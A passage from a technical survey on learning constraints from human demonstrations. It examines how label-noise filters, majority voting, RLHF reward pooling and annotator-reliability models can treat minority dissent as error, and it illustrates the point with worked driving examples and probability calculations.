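Filters for bad data have a longer history in classification, where a model learns from labelled examples and some of the labels are wrong. Yang Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analysed why remedies for wrong labels can fail on rare examples. One such remedy, loss correction, uses a known error rate to undo the expected mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, "permitted" and "forbidden", and each is wrong with probability e. If a share s of the labels for one situation are "permitted", the correction is equivalent to training on the share

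$$s' = \frac{s-e}{1-2e}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The formula moves any share above one half further up and any share below one half further down. It therefore helps if most labels for the situation are right, and does harm if most are wrong.

If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that most labels for a situation are wrong is 10.4% with three labels and about 0.04% with 25. Liu proves general bounds with the same pattern. The correction almost always beats memorising the noisy labels for examples that appear often, but it has a substantial chance of doing worse for rare examples.

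These proofs assume that every example has one true label. If the labels record what different people permit, the formula also understates the minority's share in common situations. Suppose 30% of a thousand drivers label an act "permitted" and nobody makes a mistake. A developer who assumes a 20% error rate would lower that share to 16.7%, and one who assumes 30% would lower it to zero. Collecting more labels would not help, because the minority would stay below one half.

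Liu analyses two other remedies, which have different effects on the 30%. Label smoothing mixes each label with an even split between the possible labels, so a 20% mixture raises the 30% to 34%. Peer loss, which doesn't need an estimate of the error rate, pushes each prediction towards complete confidence in one label, so it cannot preserve a divided opinion. Liu considers smoothing the safer choice for rare examples.

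Many other methods drop suspect examples instead of correcting them. They keep the examples with a small loss, meaning those whose labels the current model already predicts well. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) says that this criterion is the most common and has worked in many circumstances, but that earlier versions perform poorly on data that are both noisy and unbalanced. Its method averages each example's loss over several training rounds and reconsiders some large-loss examples.

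*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found the same problem in DermaMNIST, a collection of skin-lesion images, with 20% of the labels wrong. In Co-teaching, two networks select small-loss examples for each other. The networks kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. In smaller classes, some correctly labelled images had larger losses than mislabelled ones, and in two of those classes they had larger losses than most mislabelled images.

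The groups in that experiment are kinds of lesion, not people, and each image has a correct diagnosis. The experiment supports one step of the argument about constraints, namely that a loss-based filter can treat rare examples as errors. It could treat a driver's unusual habits the same way, but no test comparable to a biopsy could later prove the driver right.

### Unequal protection from errors

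Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) compared a majority and a minority directly in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*. They reduced CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to two classes and inverted some images to create a minority group of 30%. They then trained a network with MEIDTM, DivideMix and a robust loss, three methods designed for wrong labels. They measured calibration, which is good if, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

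Calibration for the majority held up when fewer than 25% of labels were wrong and became more sensitive to errors above 30%, while calibration for the minority was sensitive even at low error rates. The minority did not disagree with the majority about the labels, so this result does not measure how much dissent is lost. It does show that calibration can tolerate label errors for a large group but not for a smaller one, even when the smaller group supplies almost a third of the data.

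The same team found a similar pattern without noise-aware training, in census, credit and online-comment data. They flipped labels at random and compared the largest and smallest demographic groups. Calibration changed more for the smallest group in every dataset, and wrong labels in as little as 5% of the training data could significantly affect it. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a large group still has enough correct examples for the model to learn its pattern, whereas a small one has few to begin with.

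They also developed a remedy that estimates how much each label affects one group's calibration, instead of looking for labels that raise the model's overall loss. It was 10% to 40% better at finding training examples that reduce disparities than approaches that consider only the loss. To search demonstrations in a similar way, the developer would need to know which group each demonstrator belongs to and have trustworthy labels for that group to test against.

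### When filtering helps

Filters often work as developers intend. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, a 2025 paper, tested a filter on medical data in which 40% of the labels in one class were wrong.

*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* reports that dropping the most doubtful 20% of the training examples reduced the error on correct labels by 14.9% compared with a baseline. This improvement is measured across the whole test set, so it can hide worse results for a small group.

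*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a filter that discards up to 10% of the training data to protect privacy, not to clean labels. In 24 of 25 comparisons, accuracy fell by 1.5% or less. A drop that small could still include a large loss for a minority group. If a group made up 5% of the test data and its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, that alone would lower overall accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

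Noise correction can also help minorities. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) treats discrimination in past decisions as noise that a developer can remove. *GFLC* (2025), which explicitly aims to make labels fairer between groups, reports a better trade-off between fairness and performance, especially when many labels are wrong. Researchers in this work start by judging some prevailing labels to be unjust. A developer who thought the ten drivers were right about overtaking could likewise treat the other ninety drivers' restraint as the error.

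### Majority labels and models of each annotator

Annotation projects commonly ask several people to label the same item and keep the majority answer. This shrinks a minority's share of the labels. If 30% of a large pool consider a phrase hateful and three random people label each post that contains it, at least two of them will call it hateful in 21.6% of posts. If 10% consider it hateful, the figure falls to 2.8%.

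Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority voting can also create noise. The same phrase may count as hate speech in one post and not in another because different people labelled the posts, even if each person was consistent.

They compared majority labels with models of individual annotators on two collections:

| Collection | Posts | Annotators | Labels per post | Task |
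|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | 27,665 | 18 | 3.13 on average | hate speech or not |
| GoEmotions (subset) | about 54,000 | 82 | 3.58 on average | presence of six emotions |

The baseline was a BERT language model trained on majority labels. The first alternative was a separate model for each annotator. The second was a single model with one output per annotator, and the third was a multi-task model with shared layers and a separate final layer for each annotator. All three predicted how each annotator would vote and took the majority of those predictions.

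The multi-task approach, which keeps the minority's labels during training, predicted the majority label as well as the baseline or better on all seven tasks (hate speech and the six emotions). Disagreement among its predicted votes also matched disagreement among real annotators better than standard measures of uncertainty did. But Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority label, so the accuracy results do not show how well each minority view survived.

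A constraint learner could copy this design and predict a separate verdict for each driver, which would keep the ten drivers' permission visible until the developer chose a rule for combining verdicts. However, it would have less information about each person's judgments than the hate-speech collection provides, where annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average and every label is an explicit yes or no. If a driver never overtakes on the right, that doesn't show whether the driver considers it forbidden.

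*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose predicted votes count. The developer assigns jury seats to annotators with certain characteristics, so a group's influence depends on its number of seats rather than its share of the data. The system repeatedly fills those seats at random from the matching annotators, predicts each juror's decision, and reports the median of the juries' averages. Suppose one group would rate a comment 4 for toxicity and everyone else would rate it 0. If the group has four of twelve seats, every jury's average is 1.33, and if it has eight, every average is 2.67. The previous section showed that median-of-means erases a minority when each batch is a single sample. Here each batch is a full jury with reserved seats, so the minority still affects the result.

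Later work has looked for a middle way between one label for everyone and one model per person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with each other. It notes that agreement can be low on subjective tasks. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement, is 0.27 for GoEmotions and 0.46 for a hate-speech dataset.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, describes majority voting as one of the main places where demographic discrimination occurs. It reports that the resulting consensus typically reflects a Western, White and male perspective. This evidence concerns judgements about matters such as toxicity and safety, where people's experiences affect what they notice, so it is more relevant to constraints based on custom or moral judgement than to physical constraints such as walls.

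### Pooled preferences in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to train language models. Annotators compare pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the preferred ones. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly without moving too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model can register a minority that the later training erases. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer X to answer Y, and the original language model gives both equally often. Under the usual model of preferences, the difference between the two scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. After training, the odds of X against Y are

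$$9^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. At β = 1, the model still gives the minority's answer 10% of the time. At β = 0.5 this falls to 1.2%, and at β = 0.1 the odds against that answer are about 3.5 billion to one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes the underlying problem as hidden context, meaning information that affects annotators' judgements but never reaches the reward model, such as an annotator's identity or values. The paper proposes to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that everyone finds acceptable and an answer that half the annotators love and half hate can have the same average score, but their distributions differ. A developer can use this difference to detect hidden context, or to avoid answers that some people would rate very badly.

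*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) goes further and argues that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences. It proposes a separate reward for each group u, and a policy π that maximises the score of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; F_u(\pi) \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

F_u is group u's average reward, and the last term is the penalty for moving away from the original model. A small example, with the penalty left out, shows how the result differs from an average:

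| Answer | Majority's score (90%) | Minority's score (10%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Averaging selects X, while the max-min rule selects Z. Applied to constraints, the max-min rule would mostly benefit restrictive minorities. If each group gave a very low score to anything it considers forbidden, the safest policy would avoid everything that any group forbids. The ten drivers who overtake on the right would no longer be allowed to do so, unless the ban made them the worst-off group.

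The rule ignores a group's size, but a small group still provides less data for learning its reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the minority gave MaxMin-RLHF's answers worse scores as its share of the data shrank. It proposes a representation shared by all groups, so that the majority's comparisons help the system learn the minority's reward. Both methods require knowing which group each comparison came from.

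### Filters for preference data

Filters that use a reward model to detect noise can remove the preferences that distinguish a minority. *WorldPM* (2025) describes using an existing reward model to score pairs of answers from the forums Quora and StackExchange, then dropping pairs where its scores contradicted the human preference. For a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the Quora data improved results on every benchmark, while filtering the StackExchange data brought smaller gains. The benchmarks do not measure whose preferences the filter removed.

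*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the opposite filter to train a reward model for a cultural minority. It keeps comparisons where a general reward model disagrees with the minority's choice and discards the rest. About a half or a third of the data remained, and the paper reports a data efficiency of 170% to 280%. A filter like WorldPM's would therefore remove as noise the comparisons that are most useful for learning what sets a minority apart. The two papers used different data, so they suggest a risk but don't measure how much minority preference a typical cleaning step deletes.

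Filtering can affect a large number of comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, to HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 comparisons (39%) as possibly noisy. The paper notes that preferences are subjective and that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so the 39% is not an error rate.

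Cleanlab uses confident learning, which compares each label with the predictions of models that did not train on that example. The technique flags some correct labels even where true labels exist. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on 5,000 images, of which 19.7% had wrong labels. The technique flagged 22.9% of the images, and 76% of the flags were right, so it wrongly flagged about 275 images. In several other tests, at least 92% of the flags were right. Someone can look at a flagged image again and restore the correct label, but a member of the majority who reviewed a flagged preference would probably confirm the flag.

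*Preference VLM* (2025) applies similar filtering to agents that learn from comparisons of their behaviour. A model that interprets images supplies many of the comparisons, and the method presumes that a label is noisy if its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward model's prediction is too large. If a reward model has correctly learned that 90% of people prefer one behaviour, a label from the majority has a divergence of 0.11 and a label from the minority has one of 2.3. Any threshold between these values would mark only the minority's labels as noisy, even though nobody made a mistake. But the paper is mainly concerned with errors by the image model, which human feedback helps to correct, so it offers no evidence about disagreement among people.

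There is also a case for stricter filtering. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators answer without holding any real opinion, and that developers mistake this noise for human values. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency systematically pushed ratings in a particular direction. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

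The choice of filter affected the verdict on almost one prompt in five, and keeping every label would not have been neutral either. Ghafouri and colleagues look for inconsistency in a person's own answers, whereas other filters compare a label with the model's prediction. An annotator with an unusual but stable view could therefore remain in the data. So could a driver who overtakes on the right whenever the left lane is full, if the developer has data from several of that driver's trips.

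## Telling deliberate dissent from mistakes

A driver who overtakes on the right by mistake will seldom repeat it on the next trip, but one who thinks it is allowed will do it whenever it saves time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction for people who label data. It counts disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, which can be corrected, and as signal if it comes from the labellers' own beliefs and experiences. The number of passes on the right per driver often separates dissent from mistakes, while the total across drivers does not, so a developer has to know which trips belong to the same person.

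### Counting violations per person

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 drivers record ten trips each. They all believe that overtaking on the right is forbidden, but each trip carries an independent 5% chance that the driver does it by accident. About 50 of the 1,000 trips will then include a pass on the right. Now suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 17 of the drivers think the manoeuvre is permitted and do it on 30% of their trips. This produces about 51 such trips, which is nearly the same total.

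If a driver overtakes on the right in a share r of trips, the probability of seeing it in exactly m of n trips is

$$P(m) = \binom{n}{m} r^m (1-r)^{n-m}$$

For ten trips per driver, this gives the following expected numbers of drivers:

| Trips with a pass on the right | Everyone slips in 5% of trips | 17 dissenters, no slips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 83.5 |
| One | 31.5 | 2.1 |
| Two | 7.5 | 4.0 |
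| Three or more | 1.2 | 10.5 |

Mistakes are spread thinly over 40 people, while dissent is concentrated in at most 17. If the developer finds ten drivers with three or more such trips, a 5% mistake rate is not a credible explanation.

A real population will contain both kinds of driver. Suppose 17 of the 100 are dissenters and the other 83 pass on the right by mistake in 5% of trips. For any one driver, each trip with a pass on the right multiplies the odds of dissent by 0.30/0.05, which is 6, and each trip without one multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If a driver passes on the right in one trip out of ten, the probability that the driver is a dissenter is 7%. It rises to 39% for two trips, 84% for three and 98% for four.

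Estimating these rates takes at least three trips per driver, however many drivers there are. A population with two types of driver has three unknowns: the size of one type and the rate of each. One trip per driver gives only one number, the share of trips with a pass on the right, and two trips give only two, the shares of drivers who did it once and twice. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which deals with repeated judgements by language models, gives the general condition that K types with different rates can be identified only with at least 2K − 1 repetitions. The estimated rates also don't show what the types are. Rates of 5% and 30% could belong to rule-followers and dissenters, or to careful drivers and careless ones.

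More trips make judgments about individual drivers more reliable. With 30 trips per driver and a threshold of six, only about one rule-follower in 300 would cross the threshold by accident, while about 16 of the 17 dissenters would cross it.

### How often people contradict themselves

The threshold depends heavily on the slip rate, and 5% may be too low for contested questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 participants. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, participants gave their own more frequent answer at least 99% of the time. This fell to between 86% and 88% on questions where participants disagreed.

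People were therefore least consistent on the questions that divided them. If drivers who reject overtaking on the right still did it on 13% of trips, about 13 of 100 would do it on at least three of ten trips. That is more than the ten or eleven of the 17 dissenters who would do it that often. At a slip rate of 1%, almost none of the drivers who reject it would.

These reversals don't look accidental. A confirmation window followed each choice, and participants went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, and their answers were less stable when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims. Likewise, a driver who only sometimes overtakes on the right may be undecided about it rather than careless or settled in dissent.

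The measured slip rate also depends on how finely the developer describes the behaviour. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one person sorted images by visibility in May and relabelled 232 of them in August. The exact label changed for 54% of the images. But among the 161 that received a visibility class both times, 89% stayed in the same broad group, good or poor. A developer will probably get more consistent data by asking whether a driver passed on the right than by asking how close the pass was.

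Repetition can have other causes. A driver who misreads the same confusing junction every morning makes mistakes that are not independent. One way to check is to compare trips that differ in how useful the act was. Suppose a driver records 20 trips, ten of them with a full left lane, and she overtakes on the right in six, all when the left lane is full. If the six were random slips, the chance of this would be about 0.5%. The pattern suggests that she chose to overtake on the right, though she may still believe that she shouldn't have.

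### Counting abstentions

When a minority follows a stricter rule than everyone else, there are no violations to count, so a developer can only look for people who never do something that others do regularly. Suppose drivers who feel free to flash their headlights at slower cars do so on 30% of trips. The probability that such a driver doesn't flash on any of ten trips is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.028. Among 100 of these drivers, about three will therefore not flash at all, purely by chance.

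If ten of the 100 refuse on principle, the developer should expect about 12.5 abstainers, ten of them sincere. The evidence improves quickly with more trips or stronger temptation:

| Share of trips on which a free driver does it | Chance of avoiding it for ten trips | Trips needed to bring this chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 90 |
| 30% | 2.8% | 13 |
| 72% | 0.0003% | 4 |

Passing the lorry on the right is so tempting that four trips without it are stronger evidence of deliberate avoidance than ten trips without flashing. A developer can therefore learn most about restrictive demonstrators by giving them tasks in which the avoided act would be especially useful.

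The calculation assumes that every free driver is equally tempted. A patient driver may have no objection to flashing but do it only once in a hundred trips. The calculation also ignores slips. If people who object to flashing still do it by accident in 5% of trips, 40% of them will do it at least once in ten trips and be left off the list of abstainers. Allowing one exception puts most of them back on the list, but 15% of the free drivers would then pass the test too.

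Only trips on which the driver was stuck behind a slower car should count. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) shows how missing data can look like disagreement. One annotator labelled a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts, and a substantial part of the apparent disagreement was associated with the texts this annotator left blank.

### When agreement with the majority counts as skill

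Many systems estimate each person's reliability and give more weight to the reliable ones. Most descend from a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining the judgements of several observers. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes each item has one true label and that annotators' errors are independent given that label. Each annotator m has a confusion matrix, whose entry $h_m(k \mid c)$ is the probability that m answers k when the true label is c.

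Since nobody knows the truth or the matrices, the algorithm estimates them in turn. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps. The first calculates how probable each label is for item i, given everyone's answers $k_{im}$ and the share $q_c$ of items with label c:

$$P(y_i = c \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; q_c \prod_m h_m(k_{im} \mid c)$$

The second compares each annotator's answers with these estimates and updates the matrices. The steps repeat until the values settle.

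Suppose ten people judge 20 recorded manoeuvres, ten passes on the left and ten on the right. Nine people call the left passes permitted and the right passes forbidden. The tenth calls all 20 permitted. If the algorithm starts from the majority labels, the probability in the tenth person's matrix that she answers "permitted" is 1, whatever the true label. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the usual quality score as the average probability of a correct answer over the possible true labels. Her score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as for someone who tosses a coin. At the next step her answer is equally probable under both labels, so it has no effect on the result, even for the left passes, where everyone agrees with her.

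Her full matrix differs from that of a coin-tosser, who answers "permitted" half the time, but it is identical to that of someone who clicks "permitted" 20 times without watching. To tell her apart from that person, the developer needs manoeuvres that she would also reject, such as driving on the hard shoulder.

Consistency tests can miss spammers, who click without looking. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied two datasets with known spammers, a harmful-language dataset (19 spammers among 123 people) and a survey of crowd workers (40 among 207). Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Filters that treat variation as a sign of spam therefore often removed people who disagreed instead. On the harmful-language data, the two best filters did better than removing nobody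 as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and were most accurate when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody.

### Expertise in demonstrations

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, apply the idea of reliability to behaviour. Their method, ILEED, knows who recorded each demonstration and assumes a single best policy π*. Where the choices are discrete, demonstrator i follows that policy to the extent of her expertise $\rho_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise picks one of the |A| available actions at random:

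$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i \, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i}{|A|}$$

Expertise can vary with the state s, so one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. But the formula cannot represent a person who consistently prefers a different action.

In the lorry example, drivers can pass on the right, pass on the left or use the side road. If ninety drivers always pass on the left and ten always pass on the right, the likelihood is highest when the best policy is always to go left, the ninety have an expertise of 1 and the ten have an expertise of essentially zero. With one pass per driver, the log-likelihood of this solution is −11.0, compared with −32.5 if everyone shares a policy that goes right 10% of the time. The same solution has the highest likelihood for any minority below one half, so a minority of 40% would also be given an expertise of essentially zero.

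However, a developer can detect that the fit is poor. An expertise of zero means that the ten drivers choose among the three options at random. Someone choosing at random would pass on the right ten times in a row with a probability of one in 59,049. If a demonstrator with low estimated expertise behaves this regularly, the developer should suspect that they are following a different policy, or at least making a systematic error.

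In chess, agreement with the estimated best policy did track skill. Beliaev and colleagues divided endgame players into five groups by rating and withheld the ratings from ILEED, whose estimates of expertise rose from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest. When six people of varying ability controlled a robot arm, ILEED's average success rate over seven combinations of demonstrators was 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for the best alternative. Chess ratings come from winning games, so they provide an independent check on the expertise estimates, but no comparable rating could establish whether it is acceptable to overtake on the right.

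Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that a single number is a simple model of expertise and that demonstrators may be suboptimal in other ways. A follow-up, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), also estimates the direction of each demonstrator's bias. It can represent a consistent preference for the right-hand side, but it treats that preference as a bias and removes it to get closer to one true reward. A developer could inspect the estimated biases before discarding them.

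*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) models each known group as having its own true label for every item, and estimates how often each annotator departs from her own group's label. In tests on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority, older methods, including Dawid and Skene's, stayed accurate for the majority but got more of the minority's labels wrong as the groups disagreed about more items. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of individual reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes one true label per item.

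NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority, mainly because it had less data from them. Each item had five labels. If annotators are sampled at random and 20% belong to the minority, about a third of items get no minority label, and another 41% get only one, which may be a mistake. The model also needs each annotator's group as input, although Ivey and colleagues suggest that groups inferred from behaviour could replace questionnaires.

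### When ability looks like a norm

Reliability models can classify dissent as a lack of skill. Constraint learning can make the opposite error, for example by treating the difference in braking between a lorry and a sports car as a disagreement about what is forbidden. Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who avoids only failure behaves exactly like one who also avoids every state from which failure is inevitable. Anyone who enters such a state will fail, so a successful expert never enters one. Demonstrations from one vehicle therefore cannot show which of these two sets of states its driver meant to avoid.

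Suppose two drivers approach a broken-down car that blocks the whole road, and both believe only that hitting it is forbidden. One drives a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the other drives a lorry that can brake at 4. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle that is travelling at speed v and can brake at a rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so a collision is inevitable if it is any closer than that.

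| Speed | Agile car must brake by | Lorry must brake by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

The car driver will sometimes be 35 metres from the obstacle while travelling at 20 metres per second, but the lorry driver never will if she avoids the collision. If the demonstrations cover the possible states well, a learner that fits a separate constraint to each driver would forbid this state only for the lorry driver.

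Pooling the lorry's and the car's recordings marks 35 metres as a permitted distance for both. A lorry that plans its whole path under the pooled rule would still brake in time, because if it waited until 35 metres it could not avoid forbidden states later. A lorry whose controller checks only whether its current state is permitted would continue to 35 metres and then crash. An agile car that follows the constraint learned from the lorry would stay 50 metres away unnecessarily.

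Qadri and colleagues found in a simulation that the learned constraints depended on the vehicle. A car had to steer around a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it off course. Its control inputs could range from −1.5 to 1.5 in the agile version and from −0.7 to 0.7 in the less agile version. The researchers trained Kim and colleagues' method on about 200 demonstrations for each version. The learned constraints resembled the sets of states from which a separate solver found that a collision was inevitable, and the less agile car had the larger set.

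One proposal for future work is to learn one constraint for each kind of vehicle and keep only the states that every constraint forbids. Those states would approximate the obstacle if the drivers share a view of what counts as failure. But if one driver were more permissive because she disagreed with the others about what counts as failure, the procedure would remove her disagreement along with the differences in braking.

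A developer who knows each vehicle's braking power can compare the distance a driver keeps with the distance the vehicle needs to stop. If both drivers keep 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the lorry driver needs all of that distance, while the car driver needs only 25 metres. Her extra distance may reflect a norm or just caution, and trips at other speeds help to show which. At half the speed, braking takes a quarter of the distance, but a driver who believes that drivers must always stay 50 metres away will still do so. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the vehicle. In this example, distance divided by stopping distance would be such a feature.

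### Asking for reasons

Where behaviour remains ambiguous, a developer can ask the demonstrator. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to do this with text. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if the annotator who chose it no longer accepted any of the reasons given for it.

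Annotators accepted 88.6% of their own 1,933 earlier explanations, while majorities of the other three annotators accepted 82.8%. The difference is larger if a label that several people gave to the same item counts once. Counted this way, 749 of the 878 original labels remained after annotators reviewed their own work, and 642 remained after peer review. Agreement among annotators also rose more under peer review. A developer who wants to preserve dissent should therefore ask the person who acted whether they stand by what they did, since review by others can remove a view that its holder still defends.

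The same procedure would work for drivers. A month after the trips, the developer could show a driver the recording and ask why she passed on the right. "I didn't see that the left lane was free" indicates a mistake, while "the left lane was full and this was safe" indicates dissent. If she says she was late and shouldn't have done it, she acted deliberately but wasn't dissenting.

Traffic psychologists have long distinguished deliberate acts from mistakes. The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire asks people how often they do certain things and sorts these into errors, lapses of attention and deliberate violations. *Driving behaviour in adults with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* lists "undertaking" (passing on the inside) among the violations. According to *Over-speeding trend across self-reported driving aberrant behaviors*, mistakes relate to driving skill, while violations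 relate to driving style and make sense only in their social context. But the questionnaire fixes in advance which acts are violations. To find dissenters, a developer would also have to ask whether the driver considers the act acceptable.

When demonstrators dissent by not doing something, they have no act to explain, so the developer has to ask about what they didn't do. The developer could show a driver a moment when she was stuck behind a slower car and didn't flash her headlights, then ask whether she would want a self-driving car to flash its headlights there.

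Interviews take time. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators spent about 41 hours each on the two rounds. Of the automatic ways of finding errors that the researchers tested, GPT-4 did best but was still worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to generate and check the explanations, which saves labour. However, a generated explanation shows only that someone could have had a good reason for the label, so it can't establish that the annotator had one.

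### Anonymous data and very small minorities

Most of these tests fail when trips can't be linked to drivers. A developer who has 1,000 unlinked trips cannot count violations or abstentions per person, estimate anyone's reliability or go back to ask for a reason. In pooled counts, a noise rate looks the same as a share of dissenters. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a related result for anonymous comparisons between two options. These comparisons show which option people prefer overall, but no finite number of them can settle certain questions about what the disagreement means. A random code that links each driver's trips is enough for the counts, so developers don't need names.

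Even linked data may contain too few repetitions. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a collection of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user. This is below the minimum needed to separate two types by their rates, and votes on different questions do not repeat the same choice.

When dissenters are few, they are also hard to tell from rule-followers who slip repeatedly. If two of 100 drivers consider overtaking on the right permitted and the rest do it by mistake on 5% of trips, then over ten trips each, the developer can expect about 1.2 dissenters and 1.1 rule-followers to do it on three or more. In a pool of 1,000 drivers with the same two dissenters, about 11 rule-followers would reach that threshold. If the minority is restrictive instead, with two drivers in 100 avoiding something the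 rest consider permitted, about 2.8 of the others would also abstain on all ten trips by chance. With 20 trips each, that number would fall below 0.1.

Researchers can ask drivers for their reasons however small the group is. They can use the counts to make a short list of drivers, and interviews with a dozen of them may then identify the two who object to the rule. Their answers could still be excuses, particularly if overtaking on the right is illegal and they fear a fine.

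## Learning a separate constraint for each type of demonstrator

A developer who knows which ten drivers permit overtaking on the right can run any of the earlier algorithms twice, fitting one constraint to those drivers' trips and another to everyone else's. Usually nobody has labelled the trips, so the learner has to sort them and infer the constraints at the same time. The survey by Liu and colleagues treats this as a separate problem from inferring a shared constraint, and describes only one method for it. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced that method, known as MMICRL. It learns a separate constraint for each type of demonstrator, whereas the types in Shah and colleagues' clustering method have different preferences but share one forbidden set.

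### Sorting whole trajectories

The developer first decides how many types there are. For each type z, MMICRL trains a policy, a density model and a permissibility function. The density p(s, a | z) describes how common each pair of state and action is in that type's behaviour. In every round, the learner drives with each type's current policy and fits the densities to these runs. It then compares the recorded trajectories with the densities:

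$$p(z \mid \tau) = \frac{\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau} p(s,a \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau} p(s,a \mid z')}$$

Qiao and colleagues assume a uniform prior (all types are equally common), so the formula has no term for the size of each type. The learner assigns each trajectory entirely to the type with the highest value. Because the densities come from the learner's own runs, this is the type whose policy the trajectory most resembles at that point in training.

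Earlier imitation methods tried to identify the demonstrator from single steps. Qiao and colleagues object that different demonstrators often do the same thing for much of a trajectory. A permissive driver and a restrictive one behave alike on an empty road, so a classifier given a single step from that road can't tell them apart. Comparing the probability of a whole trip under each type works better, because the steps that are equally common under both cancel out. Suppose a trip has 500 steps, and the only one that differs in density is a pass on the right, which is 300 times as dense under the permissive type. The whole trip is then 300 times as probable under that type.

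They also cite a theorem that supports the use of densities. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which it produces each state-action pair, and only one policy can have a given occupancy measure. Two types with different policies must therefore have different densities. But the theorem applies to complete frequencies, and a single trip is only a small sample of them.

Evidence added up over a trip also includes differences unrelated to the constraint. Suppose most permissive drivers are also slightly faster, so that each ordinary step of a slow trip is 2% more probable under the restrictive type. Over 500 steps this multiplies to a factor of about 20,000, which outweighs the factor of 300 from the pass on the right. The learner would then classify a slow driver who passes on the right as restrictive.

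### One constraint and one policy per type

Once the learner has sorted the trajectories, it updates a permissibility function φ(s, a | z), the probability that an action is acceptable for type z. It uses the same gradient as Anwar and colleagues, but compares each type's recordings only with the runs of that type's policy. It then looks for a policy that solves

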